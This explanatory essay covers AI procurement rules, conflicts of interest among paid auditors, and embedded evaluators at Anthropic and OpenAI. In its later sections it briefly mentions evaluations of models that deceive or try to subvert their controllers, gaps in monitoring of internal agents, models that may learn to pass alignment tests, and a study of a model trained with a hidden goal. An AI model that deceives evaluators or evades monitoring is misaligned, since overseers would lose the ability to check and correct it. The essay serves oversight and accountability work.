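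The form cost far less than a CMMC certificate, but it recorded only a vendor's promise. President Biden's last cybersecurity order, in January 2025, would have required vendors to submit evidence and officials to check it. President Trump cancelled that part in June 2025. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement, calling the process burdensome, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Agencies can still use the form, but a vendor may again face different demands from different agencies, the problem that drove vendors towards the Common Criteria.

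### What AI contracts require

Two OMB memoranda of April 2025 set the main federal rules for AI. The first covers "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it once it is in use, keep people in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although a senior official can grant a waiver.

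The second memorandum covers purchasing. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, and vendors can't train commercial models on the agency's private data without its consent. The two memoranda cover logs in much less detail, and neither applies to national security systems.

More specific rules have come more slowly. In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. Seven months later the department suspended CMMC's main outside check. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed an AI clause in March 2026 that included a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours.

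The European Commission has published model contract clauses that public bodies can use when buying AI. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to build in automatic logging, which would help an investigator far more than a general right to monitor. But the clauses are voluntary, and a city that needs a system quickly may leave them out.

False statements in AI contracts could also lead to lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Suppose a developer tells an agency that a monitor reads every action the developer's AI agents take, but an engineer knows that the monitor is often off. The engineer could sue on the government's behalf and collect a share of any money recovered, even if no agent had yet done any harm. However, the false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew that the monitor was off and kept paying, the developer would have a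 good defence. Agencies that routinely waive their own rules therefore also make these lawsuits harder to win.

### Has a government turned an AI supplier away?

The closest case to a refusal on safety grounds involved xAI, whose chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. GSA reportedly dropped a plan to offer Grok to federal agencies, but in September it signed a deal to offer it for 42 cents per agency. Within a week of the posts, the Defense Department had announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

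A much larger dispute arose in early 2026, when the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March.

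The dispute shows that the government will give up a leading supplier when it cares enough about a condition, so its threat to stop buying is credible. But officials used that threat to remove a developer's restrictions, not to add monitoring. Purchasing rules serve the aims of the government of the day. Since July 2025, for example, federal buyers have also had to seek language models free of "ideological bias". Under OMB's instructions for that rule, agencies ask vendors for documents describing their models and a way for users to report bad answers, both of which could also help with safety. Still, a vendor that expects the conditions to change after the next election has less reason to invest in meeting them.

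### How much leverage is there?

In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it spent the full $800 million in one year, that would be about 1.3% of the $64 billion Gartner expected customers to spend on AI models and platforms in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered their products to agencies for $1. A developer that charges $1 has little revenue to lose, though it may care about later sales and the prestige of having a government customer.

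The government can increase its leverage by setting rules for its contractors as well. CMMC was due to cover roughly 220,000 companies. If those companies could use only AI agents with a working monitor and proper logs, developers would have far more business at stake. Small contractors would probably object, as they did to CMMC, unless the developer bore the cost.

Having few suppliers also weakens an agency's threat not to buy. If only four companies sell a good enough model and none meets a new standard, the agency must waive the standard or go without. The Air Force's experience with personal computers suggests it will waive it. A requirement that one or two developers already meet is easier to enforce, because the agency can switch to them.

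Even when a developer complies, other customers may not benefit. C2 features reached private buyers because vendors found it simpler to sell one version to everyone. But a monitor uses computing power every time it runs, so a developer might run it only for the government. Logs take up storage and raise privacy questions, so the developer has a similar reason to limit them.

Rules about products also don't cover AI systems that a developer never sells, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to make outside audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. These audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. They also want government contracts to require insurance that explicitly covers AI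 risks.

CMMC is a partial precedent, since it applies to a contractor's own network rather than the product it delivers. But it covers only systems connected with government data. A developer could reasonably ask why an agency that buys a chatbot should inspect an unrelated research model. The best answer is that the government also has to protect the people that model might harm.

The developer may still refuse. If each year it earns $50 million in profit from one government and company-wide monitoring would cost $100 million, it will give up the contract. If three governments of that size set the same condition, refusing would lose it $150 million, so it would accept. The Common Criteria already provide a way for governments to recognise one another's certificates, though agreeing on what an AI certificate should cover would probably take years.

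## Auditors paid by the firms they judge

Whatever an AI certificate covers, the simplest arrangement is for each developer to hire its own auditor. Under the Common Criteria, software vendors hired the laboratories that evaluated their products, with disappointing results. Websites and shops have also bought certificates of good behaviour, and there is better evidence on which of them got certified and what happened when the certificates were wrong.

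### Trust seals on websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, took about half a million of the most popular websites and compared those that had a seal in early 2006 with those that didn't. He relied on a company called SiteAdvisor to judge which sites were trustworthy. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs each site offered and looked for spyware.

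| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The association held after he adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

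A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites obtain it more often than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that sends its users a lot of junk mail has more to gain. A careful certifier would reject the second site, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-descriptions and complaints from the public. It received 3,416 complaints in about three years and decided that none required a member to change anything. It also earned a fee only for the sites it certified.

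The seal had been more reliable at first. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified eight years later, though he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. TRUSTe began with reputable companies, and less reputable ones could then benefit from the good name the seal had gained.

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureaus, examined its applicants more closely. Its members look better than average, though with only three bad sites the difference could be chance. But applicants had to wait, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy seals. It eventually left the market, closing the programme to new applicants.

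The TRUSTe result depends on just 50 sites, and SiteAdvisor measured things that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe replied that two of the four sites he had singled out were no longer members and that a third was on its list by mistake. It also said that an accreditation programme like its own would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which tends to support his argument. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

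### The card industry's assessors

Since 2004, the card networks have shared a standard that shops and payment processors must follow to protect card data. The largest companies need a full assessment every year, usually from an outside firm approved by the industry's standards council. The company chooses and pays the assessor.

Several companies passed and then suffered some of the largest card thefts on record:

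- CardSystems Solutions, a processor, passed an assessment by Savvis in 2004 under an earlier Visa standard. A breach the next year exposed about 40 million cards.
- The supermarket chain Hannaford passed in February 2008 while thieves were copying its customers' card numbers.
- Heartland Payment Systems passed in April 2008, with Trustwave as its assessor. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach that turned out to involve about 130 million cards.
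- Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers from its tills.

These cases don't prove that assessments were useless, because many other companies passed and had no breach. A company can also pass an assessment and stop installing fixes a month later. Visa went further in 2009 and said that no breached company had been complying with the standard at the time of its breach. This is less reassuring because investigators arrived after the theft, when they knew there was a fault to find. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach, so the certificate was of little use to Heartland by then.

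Banks and insurers have sued assessors to recover their losses. Merrick Bank, which said CardSystems had cost it $16 million, sued Savvis in 2008. Two banks sued Trustwave along with Target in March 2014 but dropped the case within weeks. Two of Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave for $30 million in 2018, nine years after Heartland's disclosure. None of these suits seems to have produced a judgment against an assessor. A bank that relies on an assessment usually has no contract with the assessor, so it faces the same legal obstacles as other outsiders who suffer purely financial losses.

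In 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessment companies to explain how they conducted assessments, including how often clients failed. The standards council also reviews assessors' reports and can suspend or expel an assessor, but clients still choose who assesses them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of the best-known AI evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from the developers they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts access and free model tokens from developers but no compensation for its risk assessments.

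Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

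The first major result came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times.

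Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that it removed more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it could be used to justify hiding almost anything interesting. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, which was one of the few ways an outsider could have learned what a developer spends on safety.

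The access was still valuable. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That criticism would have been hard to make from the public version alone.

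OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the people controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

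| Arrangement | What the developer provides | What the evaluators may see | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tokens, equipment and workspace, but no payment | Internal tools and data, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic can redact within agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Tools and computing | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
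| METR at OpenAI | Access and tokens, but no payment | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Computing, devices and workspace, but no payment | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |

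Goodfire, by contrast, will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Job offers can create a similar conflict on a smaller scale. METR disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a role at the company and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

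OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

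Apollo's two reports and Transluce's one are still to come. METR and Redwood Research have published the results of an earlier three-week test, which found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents up to July. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, possibly enough to prevent a firm conclusion.

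Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs the developer to give it access. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A developer that can decline to invite an evaluator back has some of the power of a paying client. The evaluators' main protection is the right to say when a redaction or refusal has affected their conclusions, and METR, Apollo and Transluce all have that right.

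### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe a week of testing or years of inspection. In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | How the audit works | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mostly of particular systems, that leans heavily on information from the company | The systems met the auditor's criteria, if the company's information was accurate |
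| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the whole company | The company's main safety claims hold up, unless it hid something important |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks | The company would have found it hard to hide a serious problem |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | The company didn't deceive the auditors about anything that matters |

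Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they considered the best of existing practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's autumn work at Anthropic went well beyond testing one model and could be considered a step towards AAL-2. But Anthropic withdrew the division of computing from the assessment, and Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to see it.

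Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that it has seen everything relevant. A company could show the auditor one model while running another in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Ruling that out would require trustworthy records of what the company's chips were doing, and a way to examine secrets that the company won't hand over. They suggest that AI could summarise such material for auditors, who would then have to trust the AI.

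An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. The paper therefore proposes that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews. Few auditors have the staff for that, and few developers would currently allow it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic worry, that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because developers don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor can check whether a monitor was running on a given day, but there is no settled method for checking whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. For now, audits are probably most useful for checking whether safeguards exist and work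 as described. Such checks would at least have caught OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor that depends on the company it audits has a reason to please it, so Brundage and colleagues want other payment models "urgently explored". In the meantime, they propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, using standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Brundage's coauthors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and an AI insurer, all of which could gain from more demand for audits, though such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when so few people know the subject.

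Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate and five honest auditors could examine them. Some auditors are stricter than others, and their chances of mistakenly passing the developer are 5%, 15%, 25%, 45% and 60%.

| How the auditor is chosen | Chance that the developer passes |
|---|---|
| A regulator picks one at random | 30% |
| The developer picks the most lenient | 60% |
| The developer tries all five and publishes the best result | 87% |

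The last figure assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. The chance that all five fail the developer is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.40, or about 13%.

The damage grows if developers keep choosing their auditors, because the stricter auditors lose business and may relax their standards to win it back. If every auditor ends up with a 60% chance of passing the developer, even picking one at random no longer helps. When a regulator assigns the work for a fixed fee, an auditor gains nothing by being lenient.

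The auditor gains nothing by being thorough, so somebody has to check its work. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $400,000 more than a superficial one. If a regulator repeats one audit in five and bars auditors it catches doing superficial work, which costs them $3 million in future fees, a superficial audit carries an expected penalty of $600,000. That is more than the auditor saves, so the careful audit is the better choice. Developers can still pay for the audits through a common fund, as long as none of them can use it to reward a favourable report.

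Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform like this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The researchers studied about 470 factories. For roughly half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

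The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. A regulator can also recheck a chimney's smoke far more easily than it can measure a model's tendency to deceive. And random assignment works best with many competent auditors, while only a few groups can currently assess a frontier developer.

Governments, insurers or investors could pay for audits instead. A government can fund audits that no company wants, but it may cut the budget or favour a developer it depends on. An insurer can lose money if the auditor is wrong, but only up to the limit of its policy. Investors care much less about losses to outsiders than about losses to the company. Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, by 15 December.

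Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given it clean reports while also earning large consulting fees from it. The board inspects accounting firms' work and can fine or expel them, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. An AI version should also expect to find many bad audits, and would need staff who could recognise them.

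### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits beginning in 2028. Deployers and smaller developers are exempt from the audits.

The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, so an audit would naturally check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An auditor can find that a developer promised to monitor its internal agents and didn't. But if the developer never made that promise, the auditor may have nothing to object to, so a developer that expects strict audits has an incentive to promise less. Common minimum standards would remove that incentive.

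Requiring auditors to be independent may not determine who chooses them either. Accountants count as independent of the companies that pay them if they own no shares in those companies and follow certain other rules. If developers can choose their auditors in the same way, the example of the five auditors applies, except that a developer can no longer avoid an audit altogether. The state has until 2028 to decide how much choice to allow, and could start by requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approached.

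### Licensed verifiers that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private auditors a larger role. Governments would set the goals, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and enforce them. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and could take away a regulator's licence.

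Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a milder version with what it calls independent verification organisations. A government would again set the goals and license the verifiers, but developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get some legal protection. SB 813, a 2025 California bill based on this approach, would originally have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. It stalled in the legislature.

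| | Hadfield and Clark | Fathom |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | Yes | No |
| What does the verifier do? | Writes and enforces detailed rules | Checks the developer against the government's goals |
| Why would a developer want to pass? | It can't operate legally otherwise | Legal protection and customers' trust |
| What happens to a lenient verifier? | The government can revoke its licence | The same |

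A voluntary scheme invites the adverse selection that Edelman found. The developers with the most to fear from lawsuits would be the keenest to get the legal protection, and a certificate granted by mistake would make it harder for their victims to sue. Compulsory schemes avoid adverse selection, but developers choosing a verifier will still prefer a lenient one.

Both proposals rely on competition to improve verification. Car emissions tests in New York State are a good way to check that idea, because the state sets the limits and licenses private garages, and drivers choose among them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and drivers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed them. Credit ratings, which the borrower usually pays for, show a similar pattern.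 Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and less informative as rival Fitch gained market share.

Competition can make verifiers stricter when the people who bear the losses decide which verifier to trust. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Manufacturers paid for the tests, but a lenient laboratory would have lost the insurers' confidence, and its label would have become worthless. Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI, so AI verifiers can't yet expect much pressure from them.

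Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to keep verifiers' standards up, but it can do that only if it can tell good verifiers from bad ones. For frequent harms, such as chatbots giving wrong refunds, it could compare how often they occur among each verifier's customers. For catastrophes, it would have nothing to compare until it was too late. With five developers and a 1% annual chance of disaster at each, about 95% of years would pass without one, even if the verifiers were bad.

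A government could instead test the verifiers on models with known faults. Anthropic ran a similar test for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not. A licensing authority could run such tests every year with new faults and publish each verifier's results.
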